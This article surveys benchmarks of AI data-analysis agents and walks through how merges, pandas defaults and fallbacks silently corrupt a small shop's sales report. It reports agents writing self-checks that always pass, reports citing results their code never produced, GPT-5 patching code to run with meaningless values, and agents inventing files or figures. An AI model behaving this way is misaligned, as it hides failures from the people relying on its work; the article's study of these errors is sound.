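Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork, got all 130 questions right. Seven agents made the same mistake on a question that asked how much cash had come in from issuing shares. The answer was 26.4 million, but they reported the total balance of share capital, 933.6 million. Both figures come from the same model of the company, so the larger one doesn't look wrong.

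Many agents added their own error checks to the workbooks, but these often gave false reassurance. One agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. In a workbook by Grok 4.6, a master cell showed "OK" unless some check displayed the word "FAIL", so it still showed "OK" when a check itself broke and displayed an error code. Poeltl and colleagues found this kind of fault in dozens of workbooks from several agents.

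### Arithmetic is rarely the problem

Several of these studies also sorted the errors by cause. Sourati and colleagues had three language models label 790 wrong values. The most common cause, at 40.5%, was choosing the wrong slice of the data, such as the wrong column or filter. Another 26.4% came from misreading documents or web pages, 16.4% from trouble producing the answer, such as code that never ran, and only 9.1% from calculation. The labels are rough, since individual models put the share for the wrong slice between 32% and 46%, but this kind of error was also the most common in the audit of DS-STAR.

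In 32% of the cases that the three strongest models got wrong, the correct value had appeared in the output of their own code. For example, when asked what share of a region's economy goes to research and development, Claude Opus 5.5 used a stored average, even though it had already calculated the right figure from the totals.

Poeltl and colleagues examined every MBABench-2.0 attempt with a wrong result and traced 44% to misread instructions and 28% to poor professional judgment. One agent, for instance, paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Another 15% were technical failures, such as blank answer cells or visible error codes, and 11% were mistakes in building the model. The remaining 2% were implausible results that the agent let through, such as a share of customers that grew past 100%.

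The mix of causes changes as models improve. Misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the wrong results among the Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52% among the weaker agents. The better agents made far fewer technical and building errors but just as many reading and judgment errors. Technical failures are often visible, whereas a misread instruction usually produces a tidy workbook. So the total number of errors may fall while the silent share rises.

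The breakdown in *DSAEval* (2026) is broader and harder to interpret. The researchers gave 641 data science problems to 13 models, mostly from late 2025, and had two language models score the work out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 8.16. They then sorted the judges' criticisms of 8,308 runs that scored below 10, and one run could fall into several groups:

| What the judges criticized | Share of imperfect runs |
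|---|---|
| Part of the request missing | 52.1% |
| Charts or results misinterpreted | 41.8% |
| Data misunderstood | 39.2% |
| Wrong method or statistical reasoning | 35.3% |
| Faulty preparation of the data | 29.6% |

Thirteen models each attempted 641 problems, for a total of 8,333 runs, and nearly every run counted as imperfect. The percentages describe what judges complained about, and many of the complaints were probably minor. Missing parts were again the most common complaint. The researchers also found reports that stated accuracy scores or settings that the code had never produced, sometimes after the code had failed. They call this "failure masking".

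### From a test to an office request

None of these rates is the chance that the shop's owner will get a wrong answer. Most of the tasks are much harder than adding up sales from two short files, and researchers chose some of them because they were hard. The owner's question is closer to the easy tasks on DABStep, where even DS-STAR with a cheap model was right about six times in seven.

Other differences make real work riskier than a test. *SpreadsheetBench 2* required every task to have exactly one solution, and the MBABench-2.0 team rewrote its instructions to remove ambiguities. People at work send vaguer requests and have no answer key, and a wrong answer may go into a report.

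Agents in DAYJOB and GDP.xlsx work alone, and those in DAYJOB are instructed not to ask for clarification. At work, the owner could answer a question from the model or object that South has never sold that much. Benchmarks of this kind do not measure how often such exchanges catch a silent error.

Another reason for caution is that each error rate applies to one model, one agent and one date, and scores are changing quickly. The best scores on KramaBench rose from around 50% to 82% within a year. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably overstate the errors of today's best models, while someone using a free or older model may get worse results than the top models on any of these lists.

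Direct comparisons between AI and people are scarce. KramaBench has a human score, but the results that later papers reproduce do not separate the experts' silent errors from their loud ones. Finley and colleagues describe how GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations, has experts compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which and choose the better one. This measures preference, and a reviewer may prefer a polished report that contains a wrong total.

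Poeltl and colleagues chose not to report a human pass rate for MBABench-2.0 because, they argue, it would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work. Those objections are sound, but they apply equally to the agents, whose results varied a great deal with the software around them.

The 41.8% of DS-STAR's answers that were silently wrong cannot be compared directly with the 44% of professional spreadsheets in which auditors found an error that changed a result. The spreadsheets were finished workbooks with many figures each, and one wrong figure was enough to count. DS-STAR's answers counted as wrong only if they scored zero on a single task, and many of those tasks were difficult. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same everyday requests and files, then check both sets of answers against one key.

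## Stating the question and loading the files

The shop's owner types, "Which region sold more last quarter, and what did the average customer spend?" Unlike most benchmark tasks, that request leaves several decisions open. The model's code will settle any that the owner doesn't, usually in a line the owner never reads.

### What a short question leaves open

"Last quarter" could mean the last calendar quarter, the shop's financial quarter or the past 90 days. "Sold" could mean sales before or after refunds, with or without tax. "The average customer" is also ambiguous, since the average in the shop's files is 400 per order but about 467 per customer. The owner also hasn't mentioned the 1,300 in sales from customers with no known region. South leads North by only 300, so those sales could reverse the answer, and a report that omits them without a note will look complete.

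With two options each for the dates, the refunds, the average and the unknown regions, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible reports. The code for all 16 would run, and the arithmetic in each would be right.

Models rarely ask which reading of a question the user means. *ConDABench* (2025) gives two reasons. Training pushes a model to produce an answer every time, and one reading is usually slightly more probable than the others, so the model keeps choosing it. If that is right, asking the same question twice is a weak check, because both answers may rest on the same reading.

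In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could often recognize ambiguous questions when asked to judge the wording, but they seldom asked for clarification when just given the question. Supplying background text made their answers more accurate but also made them less likely to ask, even when the question was ambiguous. Uploading a file may have the same effect, though the experiment tested question answering, not data analysis.

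### How often agents guess

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents guess without telling the user. It pairs prediction tasks that have clear instructions with ambiguous versions of the same tasks. In 51 tasks, the ambiguous version hides which column the agent has to predict. One original task, about demand for shared bikes, asks the agent to predict the column "count". In the ambiguous version, that column is named "val_1", a second column named "val_2" holds equally believable numbers, and the instruction is to "predict value". People and language models checked that both readings remained plausible.

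Five models attempted both versions as agents. The agents could point out the problem but had nobody to ask. In 39% to 63% of the ambiguous runs, the agent predicted the wrong column and submitted a valid file. Agents mentioned the issue in their final answer in at most 4% of runs, even though some had noticed it in their working notes.

In another round, the agent could send one question of fewer than 50 words before it started modeling, and a language model with access to the answer replied truthfully.

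| Model | Wrong column, no chance to ask | Wrong column, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% |

The middle column is a poor measure of skill, because an agent can only guess between two equally plausible columns. The more important findings are that the agents guessed without telling anyone and that one answered question removed most of the errors.

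In the other 61 tasks, the column was clear but the researchers hid how they would score the result, much as a user might ask for the "best" products without defining "best". Between 16% and 62% of runs failed silently. Some agents aimed for the wrong measure, while others submitted a trivial answer, such as the same value for every row.

Asking questions helps only if the agent recognizes when it needs to, and Stoisser and colleagues found no instruction that made agents do this reliably. When the instructions encouraged questions, agents also asked about clear tasks, and 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions on the column tasks were about style preferences. With more restrictive instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the ambiguous column tasks and none of the clear ones. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring rule.

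These rates don't apply to everyday requests, because the researchers added the ambiguity on purpose, the tasks involved prediction models, and all five AI models are now several versions old. Real column names are also clearer than "val_1" and "val_2". Still, a sales file with columns named "amount" and "amount_net" is ambiguous in much the same way.

### Listing the assumptions first

One remedy is to ask the model to list its assumptions before it writes any code. The list is in English, so the owner can change "average per order" to "average per customer" without reading Python. Otherwise, the owner has to rely on the report to mention the choice.

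AI models often don't state the assumptions their code depends on. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined code that models wrote to predict risks in child welfare, health care and employment. The method it studied is valid only under certain assumptions, for example that the records include whatever influenced who received help. Among responses that used the method correctly, only 2.4% of those from an initial set of models named even one key assumption, compared with 21.1% of those from a set of frontier models. Claude Opus 5.5 named one in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses, so at least one leading model can do this without a reminder.

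In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman tested something close to listing assumptions. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 data-preparation tasks with known hazards, such as mixed units or sources that disagreed. On its own, the model warned of 74% of the hazards that counted toward its score. The researchers then added a planning step, in which the model wrote down the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover, and a checking step after the work. With both steps, it warned of 90%.

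The model's overall task score also rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman credit 57% of that gain to planning and only 6% to second attempts after a failed check. Much of the rest came from software that accepted badly formatted answers, which is unrelated to assumptions.

Naming a hazard in the request also seems to help. Without the planning step, Haiku warned about 57% of the hazards when the request named none, and 76% of the hazards that the request did name. The two groups of tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but an owner who knows of a hazard in a file should mention it.

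Planning didn't help two weaker models. In some tasks, Haiku wrote a constraint into its plan, didn't follow it while working, and then didn't catch the lapse when it checked its work. So even when a list of assumptions is good, the code may not follow it. The list should still be more valuable than the plan, which was for the model's own use, because the owner can correct it. Chen and Arifuzzaman didn't test that.

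Planning is worth requesting because it adds only about a third more computing per task. The owner could write, "Before you calculate anything, list the choices you have to make about dates, refunds, averages and customers without a region, and wait for my reply." Settling those choices in the first message is even better. The owner could ask for total sales by region for orders dated April 1 to June 30, after refunds, with unknown regions shown separately, and for total sales divided by the number of different customers.

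### Questions that the files cannot answer

Even a precise question can't be answered correctly if the files lack the necessary data. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect such problems, using 2,340 tasks made by altering the files of existing data-analysis tasks and reviewed by human experts. Of these, 1,205 remove or contradict something the answer depends on, such as a column, a few values or a whole file. The other 1,135 rearrange the data or add irrelevant material without changing the right answer.

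For the first group, the right response is to decline or ask for clarification. A model earned a full point if it did so for the right reason, half a point if it noticed the problem but gave an answer anyway, and nothing otherwise. GPT-5.5 scored highest of eight models, averaging 24% of the available points. Claude Sonnet 5 earned 14% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%.

The eight models together earned 16.5% of the points for noticing missing information, but only 0.5% for noticing that two pieces of information conflicted. In one case, a ledger listed the same product and barcode range twice, with 43 units in one row and 25 in the other. The correct total was 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which row was right. Claude Sonnet 5 counted both rows and reported 1,176.

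Shi and colleagues looked more closely at failures on one of their two sets of tasks and found that about three quarters were answers given without a warning. Some of their verdicts are strict, though. They blanked out one transaction amount in a file of 21 suppliers, asked for the average, and counted it as a failure when a Gemini model averaged the other 20. Many analysts would have done the same, although a careful one would have mentioned the blank.

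### Opening the files

Once the question is settled, the program has to load the files. Python code usually does this with pandas, a free library for working with tables. If the code leaves out a setting, pandas uses its default, which suits tidy files better than the messier ones people keep at work.

Suppose the owner keeps the orders in an Excel workbook with one sheet per month, and the first sheet holds the first three orders. By default, pandas reads only the first sheet, so the total comes to 600 instead of 2,800.

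Reading every sheet can cause a different problem when the month appears only in the sheet's name. Shi and colleagues combined ten monthly staff sheets into one, without adding a column for the month, and asked which store had the highest average employee age in each month. GPT-5.5 detected that the month was missing, but then used the month each employee was hired instead, producing a tidy table that answered a different question.

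Hidden rows cause a mismatch between what the owner sees and what the program reads. If the owner has filtered out two canceled orders, for 600 and 700, the screen shows orders worth 1,500. By default, pandas ignores the filter and loads all seven orders, worth 2,800. An analysis can also leave out hidden rows that it should include, as with the property workbook in which Muse Spark missed a tenancy that a filter had hidden.

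A program can also mistake a totals row for data. If the last line of the orders sheet reads "Total 2,800" and the program counts it as another order, the sum doubles to 5,600. Shi and colleagues tested this kind of error by adding rows clearly marked as summaries, samples or checks to data files. Of the 12 changes they tried, none of which should have altered the correct answer, adding these rows made the largest share of previously correct answers wrong for every model. Reorganizing the sheets of a workbook came second for seven of the eight models, while shuffling rows or columns had relatively little effect.

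On average, the harmless changes made 9% of Claude Sonnet 5's originally correct answers wrong, and 13% of GPT-5.5's. So the model best at declining impossible questions was not the best at handling untidy files.

#### Numbers, dates and blanks

A program also has to assign a data type to each column. Pandas stores an account number such as 00417 as the number 417 because it contains only digits. In the shop's files, customer 0101 becomes 101. This alone doesn't change any total, but it causes problems if another file stores the same customer as the text "0101", or if 00417 and 417 are different accounts, whose sales would then be combined. Excel, which also turned gene names into dates, drops leading zeros when someone opens a plain-text table in it, so they may be gone before the upload.

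Dates are worse because a misread date is usually still a real date. In Britain 03/04/2026 means April 3, but pandas puts the month first by default and reads it as March 4. A British shop's order would move from the second quarter to the first.

Only dates with a day of 12 or lower can switch in this way. A year has 12 × 12 = 144 such dates, and 12 of them, such as 04/04, are the same either way. That leaves 132 dates, or 36% of the year, that pandas could silently misread.

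The other dates may reveal the problem. For example, 25/04/2026 can only be April 25, because there is no 25th month. Recent versions of pandas guess the format from the first date in a column and stop with an error if a later date doesn't fit. A column that begins with 03/04/2026 and later contains 25/04/2026 would therefore cause an error instead of being silently misread.

Code can suppress that error with the setting errors="coerce", which replaces any value that pandas cannot read with a missing one. The program then runs to the end, but the April 3 order is now dated March 4, the April 25 order has no date, and a report on the second quarter leaves out both.

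The same setting works on numbers. A column of amounts may contain "n/a" where nobody entered a figure, and turning that into a missing value is reasonable. But the setting does the same to "700 USD". If the owner had typed the last order like that, it would become a blank, and the total would fall to 2,100 because pandas skips blanks when it adds up a column. Without the setting, the conversion would have stopped with an error quoting the text it couldn't read.

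By default, pandas treats "n/a", "NA" and several similar entries as missing when it opens a plain-text table. A company that uses "NA" as its code for North America can lose that region's label this way.

#### Assumed layouts

Code also relies on assumptions about how a file is arranged, and the model may make them after seeing only a few rows, or none. Chen and Arifuzzaman describe a file that lists the companies in the S&P 500 share index for each date. A model assumed the common layout, with one column per company, but the file put all the company codes for a date into a single cell, separated by commas. The model rewrote its code until it ran out of attempts, so the failure was obvious. If the code had picked out only the first company in each cell, it would have produced a normal-looking table that tracked one company's shares instead of the index.

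Documentation doesn't always prevent such mistakes. When the notes supplied with a dataset described a format different from the file's, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to mention the discrepancy in 18 of 19 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 18, though both models almost always warned about mismatched units.

Repeated column names can mislead a model too. If two columns are both headed "Total Score", pandas keeps the first name and changes the second to "Total Score.1". Shi and colleagues put two such columns in a file of staff evaluations. GPT-5.5 compared them and found that they differed in 399 rows. It then chose the one named exactly "Total Score", although that name reflected only which column came first. The share of high performers was 58% using one column and 70% using the other, but the report presented 58% as definite.

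### Fallbacks

Many of these problems would stop the program with an error, but a fallback makes them silent. In Python, programmers usually write a fallback with "try" and "except". If a line under "try" fails, Python runs the lines under "except" instead of stopping. Those lines can print a warning and end the program, or they can substitute a value and continue.

The harm a fallback does depends on the value it fills in. Customer 0105 has no region in the shop's file. If the code enters "Unknown", the gap stays visible and that customer's 600 in sales gets its own line in the report. Code also commonly fills blanks with the most frequent value in the column. Here that is South, but only because customer 0104 has a duplicate row. This fallback would raise South's sales from 900 to 1,500.

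*AIRA* (2026), which proposes a way to inspect AI-written code, reports that this habit is widespread. It describes AI-written code as suppressing errors and continuing to run in a degraded state, with no sign of this in the output. Typical forms include "try" instructions that catch any error across long stretches of code, and functions that return a value suggesting success after a failure.

TrustDABench contains examples of models giving answers when the data they need is missing. One task asked how many people appeared in both of two lists, and the right answer was 30. After the researchers removed one of the files, Qwen3.6 27B found that it was missing and wrote code that printed a count of zero in that case. Its final answer was "0". In another task, the researchers deleted the total score from the staff evaluations. A Gemini model made a new one by averaging four partial scores and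 reported that 16% of the staff were high performers. With the real column, the share was well over half.

Agents that fetch data from online services face a similar problem when a search comes back empty. In *SilentProbe* (2026), an agent searched for "information security", then "security" and "cybersecurity", and got no results each time because the service filed those records under "it". In the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, agents retried with a different term only 11 times and never found the data. Most responses included some hedging, but agents still wrongly reported that nothing existed in 41% of cases and gave an invented figure in 12%.

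#### The missing-column test

In January 2026 Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds credit-risk models, described in the magazine IEEE Spectrum a small test of fallbacks. His code tried to add 1 to a column that did not exist, so Python stopped with an error. He gave the error to nine versions of the models behind ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. No correction could work, because the data wasn't there.

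GPT-4 gave a useful response all ten times. GPT-4.1 usually wrote code that listed the columns in the table, which would have led the user to the problem. GPT-5 made the code run every time by adding 1 to each row's position in the table, which produced a column with the right name but meaningless numbers.

Twiss suspects that training is the cause. If companies count a user's acceptance of code as a success, they reward code that runs, and the users least able to spot a bad result will accept such code most readily. He presents this as an educated guess, without inside knowledge of how the companies train their models. *AIRA* and *ConDABench* offer similar explanations, but agreement among outside observers is weak evidence of how companies actually train their models.

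The test also used only one error and ten attempts per model, and its request for no commentary discouraged the most helpful response, a sentence about the missing column. But the situation it imitates is common, because an agent that repairs its own code after a KeyError faces the same choice as GPT-5 did.

Later tests support part of what Twiss found. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks and withheld every fact that the work required. The agents reported that they were stuck in only 17 of 46 runs. Claude Opus did so in all eight of its runs, Claude Fable in six of eight, Sonnet in two of eight and Haiku in one of eight. GPT-5 never did so in eight runs, nor did GLM-5.2 in six. Haiku invented the missing file in three of its runs.

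GPT-5's record fits Twiss's result, but Opus, a capable recent model, reported a gap every time. All four Claude models ran in the same software, so the large differences among them must come mainly from the models. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each ran in different software, which may account for part of their results. Mohammadi and colleagues studied programming and did not compare older models with newer ones, so we can't tell from their results whether the problem is getting worse.

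TrustDABench gives some reason to doubt a steady decline, at least at OpenAI. GPT-5.5, which is newer than GPT-5, was the best of the eight models at refusing to answer when data was missing, although it still gave an unsupported answer or none in about two thirds of the impossible tasks.

Users can tell the model to stop and report any missing column or file instead of filling it in. Shi and colleagues found that warning models about such problems in the prompt raised their scores noticeably, especially for the stronger models, but the scores stayed low. The instruction takes only one sentence and is worth adding, but users still need a way to check whether the model followed it.

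## Merging tables

After loading both files, the code has to attach a region to each order, which usually takes one line of Python. That line sets the key and the type of merge. If the type is left out, pandas uses an inner merge, so code written by a model can do an inner merge without the word "inner" appearing in it.

### The shop's orders, row by row

For each order, the program looks for rows in the customers file with the same customer number. The result has one row per match, so an order with two matches appears twice, each time with its full amount. If there is no match, an inner merge leaves the order out, while a left merge keeps it with a blank region.

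| Order | Matching rows in customers file | Inner merge | Left merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101, 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0101, 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 0102, 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 0103, 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 0104, 500 | 2 | 500 and 500 | 500 and 500 |
| 0105, 600 | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 0106, 700 | 0 | no row | 700 |
| **Rows** | | 7 | 8 |
| **Total** | | 2,600 | 3,300 |

The inner merge counts customer 0104's order twice and drops customer 0106's order. The total is 2,600 instead of 2,800, and South's sales are 1,400 instead of 900. But the result has seven rows, the same as the orders file, because one error added a row and the other removed one. An owner who compared only the row counts before and after would find nothing wrong. The totals can also match by chance, as they would have here if customer 0104's order had been for 700, the same amount as the missing order.

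The left merge keeps the 700 order but still counts the 500 order twice, which gives eight rows and a total of 3,300. It doesn't prevent repeated rows, and it prevents lost rows only in the table that the code lists first. If the code lists the customers file first, the merge keeps every customer instead of every order, so customer 0106's order disappears again and the total returns to 2,600.

A customer number that appears *a* times in one table and *b* times in the other produces *a* × *b* rows in an inner merge. Customer 0101 gets 2 × 1 = 2 rows, which is right, since there are two orders. Customer 0104 gets 1 × 2 = 2 rows, which is wrong, since there is only one order. Customer 0106 gets 1 × 0 = 0 rows, so that customer's order is lost. The official pandas guide, *Merge, join, concatenate and compare*, notes that repeated keys can enlarge a table so much that the computer runs out of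 memory, an error the user would notice.

To get the right answer, seven rows totaling 2,800, the code has to delete the second row for 0104 from the customers file and then do a left merge that starts from the orders. If it removes repeated customer numbers from the orders file instead, it deletes customer 0101's second order and 200 in real sales. Removing identical rows after the merge works on this data, but the orders file has no order numbers, so if a customer had bought twice for the same amount, the code would delete one of those purchases.

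### Keys that should match but don't

A program matches keys character by character, so it treats "0103" and "0103 " with a space at the end as different customers, and likewise "ab12" and "AB12". If one customer number in the shop's file had a stray space, an inner merge would drop that customer's orders, and the owner would see only a slightly lower total. A left merge would keep the orders but list them without a region.

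Losing leading zeros usually affects the whole column. Suppose pandas has loaded the customer numbers in the orders file as 101 and 102, while the customers file holds them as the text "0101" and "0102". Pandas stops with an error if the code tries to merge the two columns, because one holds numbers and the other holds text. An agent may fix the error by converting the numbers to text, but "101" still doesn't match "0101", so the code runs and an inner merge returns an empty table.

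Users can easily spot an empty table if they see it, but an agent may report a finding based on it. *DataSage* (2025) describes an agent that had to judge whether a summer marketing campaign affected sales. One table stored its dates as text and the other as dates, so no rows matched, and the agent reached the misleading conclusion that the campaign had "no impact". The user would have had no reason to suspect that the comparison contained no data.

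Mismatched keys are common in companies. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies building data agents and found the same item labeled differently in different databases. They then wrote 104 questions, 73% of which require matching such keys. GPT-5.5 did best, answering 57% correctly, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (52%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (48%).

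Agents cope well when the mismatch between keys follows a rule. In a dataset about books, "bid_123" in one table corresponds to "bref_123" in the other, and all three agents scored 93%. In a dataset about government contracts, the researchers swapped characters at random, as a poor scanner might, so that 0 became O or 5 became S. They did this separately in each table, so no single rule could repair the key. The agents scored between 34% and 50% there, although the contract amounts were also messy, which made the questions harder.

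Those scores come from runs in which the agents received notes on how the data was damaged. Without the notes, the agents never discovered the damaged contract keys, did less checking and returned wrong answers. But the notes changed the overall scores by at most five percentage points in either direction. One agent had the right answer, but after reading a note about damaged keys that didn't affect its question, it decided that its answer must be wrong and replaced it.

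### Matches between the wrong rows

A merge can also match rows that don't belong together, for example when their keys are blank. Suppose two people pay 50 each at the counter without giving a customer number, and the customers file has a half-finished row with the region North but no number. According to the pandas documentation, its merge function matches blank keys with each other, so the code would credit North with an extra 100. Standard SQL never treats one blank as equal to another, so the same inner merge in a database would drop both orders. The owner could get different totals from the same files, depending on which language the model used.

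If the tables have no customer numbers, the code may have to match on names, which people spell in different ways. Approximate matching treats two names as the same if they are similar enough. "Jon Smith" is one letter away from both "John Smith" and "Joan Smith", so a program can easily pick the wrong one. The number of rows and the total would still be right, but the money would be listed under the wrong person.

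A looser matching rule finds more true matches but also more false ones. According to *Uber-Join* (2026), different settings for this kind of merge can give results of very different quality, and the difference is visible only in the matched pairs themselves. Language models judge pairs well because they can use background knowledge, such as that CHOP is the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. In the tests for *Uber-Join*, at least 96% of the pairs a model accepted were correct, which is good but still allows up to 40 wrong matches in 1,000 accepted pairs.

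Knowledge about the world can mislead a model too. One error in *EcoTable* (2026) came from a model treating "Google Cloud LLC" as the same company as its parent, "Alphabet Inc". That could be right when adding up spending by corporate group, but if the table were used to chase unpaid invoices, the reminder would go to the wrong company.

The code can also use the wrong column as the key. If it names no key, pandas merges on every column name that the two tables share. If both of the shop's files had a column called "date", one for the day of the order and the other for the day the customer signed up, the merge would keep only orders placed on the day of sign-up. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a database of trading cards. The AI-written query matched the "id" column of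 the cards table with the "id" column of the sets table, although one numbers cards and the other numbers sets, so card 7 would appear to belong to set 7.

### Keys with a missing part

Sometimes one column is not enough to identify a row. Suppose the shop saves a clean customer list at the end of each month and stacks the three lists for the quarter into one file. Each customer number now appears three times, so it takes both the number and the month to identify a row. If the code merges the orders with this file on the number alone, seven orders become 21 rows and the total becomes 8,400.

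An owner who knows roughly what the shop takes in a quarter would notice the inflated total. But because the merge counted every order three times, the average order would still be 400 and each region's share would still be correct. A report made up of averages and percentages would not reveal the problem. If a customer had moved from North to South in May, however, the same order would count toward both regions.

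*Grain Theory* (2026) describes how this can happen midway through an analysis. In a table of order lines, the order number and the line number together identify a row. If one step drops the line number, the table seems to have one row per order but still has several, and the next merge on the order number repeats rows. This merge would still pass a formal rule for checking merges, because the rule assumes that each key appears only once.

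### Tables merged with no key

In Yan and colleagues' audit, the agent that turned two top-five rankings into 25 rows had not specified which rows to pair. It should have matched the entries by rank. Merging the shop's files without saying which rows to pair would match each of the seven orders with all six customer rows, giving 42 rows and a total of 16,800.

The reader can spot this error from the length of the table, unless a later step hides it. If the code shows only the first five rows, the reader gets a table of the expected size in which the first list's winner appears five times. If the code adds up the amounts, the reader sees only a total that is six times too high.

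### How often AI-written merges fail

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a model turns a question into an SQL query. Nearly all wrong queries in these tests fail silently. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes that a model called CodeS made on BIRD, a widely used set of database questions. Of 667 wrong queries, 658 (98.7%) had a valid form but the wrong meaning.

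Only some of these errors involve merges. Shen and colleagues tested three systems with GPT-3.5 on BIRD, and one of them again with GPT-4o, then labeled the wrong queries by hand. They recorded 2,620 errors. About 100 (3.8%) came from comparing the wrong columns, usually in a merge, and another 212 (8%) involved a missing, unnecessary or wrong table. The true share of merge errors may be higher, because about a third of the errors were in queries too badly wrong to classify.

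Sixty of the 100 wrong-column errors came from one system, CHESS. It had removed the key columns, which show how the tables fit together, to shorten the material it gave the model. Its developers fixed the fault after Shen and colleagues reported it. The same problem could arise with any tool that summarizes files before passing them to a model.

Newer results also depend on what counts as a merge error. *Reward Blindness* (2026) covers four systems that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,534 BIRD questions. An automatic check flagged a wrong matching condition in less than 1% of cases and a poor choice of route between tables in 5% to 12%. Such a route can still lead to the right answer, so the second figure probably overstates the errors.

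In tests of stronger models, merges cause few of the remaining failures. Qwen 3.6 Max failed on 982 business questions in *EntSQL* (2026). Wrong filters caused 54.6% of these failures, and merge errors were rare enough that the researchers put them under "other". *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) examined the 64 failures left after a system matched human accuracy. At most five involved a merge, and 44 came from ambiguous questions.

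Researchers disagree about whether questions get harder as they require more merges. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found accuracy of 48% on questions that needed no merge and 45% on those that needed three or more. *SQLMorph* (2026) expanded existing questions so that they needed additional merges, and the accuracy of all three systems tested fell as the number of merges rose. *SQLMorph* isolates the effect of merges better because it compares versions of the same question, whereas the questions with many merges in the first study may have been easier in other ways.

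These results are probably better than someone who uploads spreadsheets would get. Test databases usually come with a description of the tables and how they connect, whereas the shop's files have only column names. Ma and colleagues used contract data they had deliberately damaged, which may be closer to real office files, but they didn't count merge errors separately. The nearest figure for ordinary files is that 12.4% of DS-STAR's delivered answers went wrong in reshaping or combining data. This figure covers more than merges and comes from a cheap model.

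The answer keys contain merge errors too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin et al., 2026) audited human-written questions and answers from two SQL tests and found mistakes in 52.8% of the examples from BIRD and 62.8% of those from Spider 2.0-Snow. In four Spider examples, a merge or a similar operation had multiplied the rows and the human expert hadn't removed the repeats.

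Jin and Zhu also drew 100 BIRD examples at random and corrected the 48 that had errors. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% on the corrected set. In five of the cases that changed, CHESS had correctly counted each item once, while the official answer had counted repeats. Published error rates can therefore count correct answers as errors, and a query that repeats a mistake in the official answer is marked correct.

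### Why a model may not know that a key repeats

The most common type of mistake Jin and Zhu found was misunderstanding the data, and finding it required running queries on the database, not just reading the question and the code. For example, a student club's budget table has several rows per event, which the code for a merge on the event number doesn't show.

A language model has the same difficulty. A file called "customers" with a column called "customer" suggests one row per customer, but a plain spreadsheet doesn't guarantee it. The model usually prints a few rows and writes the merge based on those. A five-row preview of the shop's short customers file would include both rows for 0104, but a five-row preview of the orders file would stop before customer 0106.

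In a longer file, a preview is a poor way to check for repeats. Suppose one customer appears twice, at random positions, in a file of 10,000 rows. The chance that both copies are among the first five rows is about one in 5 million. Even if 500 customers appear twice, the chance of seeing both copies of any of them is only about one in 10,000. A repeat in the preview proves that the key is not unique, but the other rows can contain repeats even if the preview has none.

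To find out whether keys repeat, the model has to write code that counts repeated keys in the whole file, which takes one more line. The merge function in pandas can also check this with a setting called "validate", which stops the merge with an error if a key that should be unique repeats. The setting is off by default. The code also has to choose a rule that fits the data, because requiring unique keys in both files would reject customer 0101's two genuine orders.

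Looking at the data before writing the query seems to help. In *DIVER* (2026), a model made merge errors on 14.4% of 154 BIRD questions. When a system first looked up evidence in the database, that fell to 9.8%, a difference of only about seven questions. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) includes AI-generated instructions for a data agent to inspect sample values and basic counts, and to settle the unique key and the merge keys before calculating anything. But the agent does this "internally", so the user doesn't learn what it decided.

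A model can detect a repeated entry and still count it, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it added up both conflicting rows in the product ledger that Shi and colleagues had altered.

The owner can't see the merge but knows what the files should contain. Third Bit's *Coding*, a set of teaching notes on writing code with AI, recommends naming the key, describing what should happen to rows without a match, and asking which type of merge the model used and why. For the shop, the request could be: "Match the files on customer number. Keep every order, even if the customer is missing from the customers file. That file should list each customer once, so show me any number that appears twice before you continue." Checking for repeated numbers matters most when the repeated rows disagree. If one row put customer 0104 in North and the other in South, code that kept the first row would use whichever region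 was listed first, and only the owner could say which was right.

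## Calculating the figures and writing the report

Suppose the model merged the shop's files with the default inner merge, and nobody noticed the doubled order or the missing one. The next line of code groups the merged rows by region and adds up the amounts. By default, pandas leaves out rows whose group is blank, so customer 0105's 600 disappears at this step. SQL would have kept it, because it puts blanks in their own group.

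| | The report shows | The files contain |
|---|---|---|
| North, sales | 600 | 600 |
| South, sales | 1,400 | 900 |
| Customer with no region | not shown | 600 |
| Customer missing from the customers file | not shown | 700 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **2,800** |
| North, average per customer | 200 | 300 |
| South, average per customer | 467 | 450 |

North's total is the only correct figure in the report. South appears to lead by 2.3 to 1, but the ratio is 1.5 to 1 among orders with a known region.

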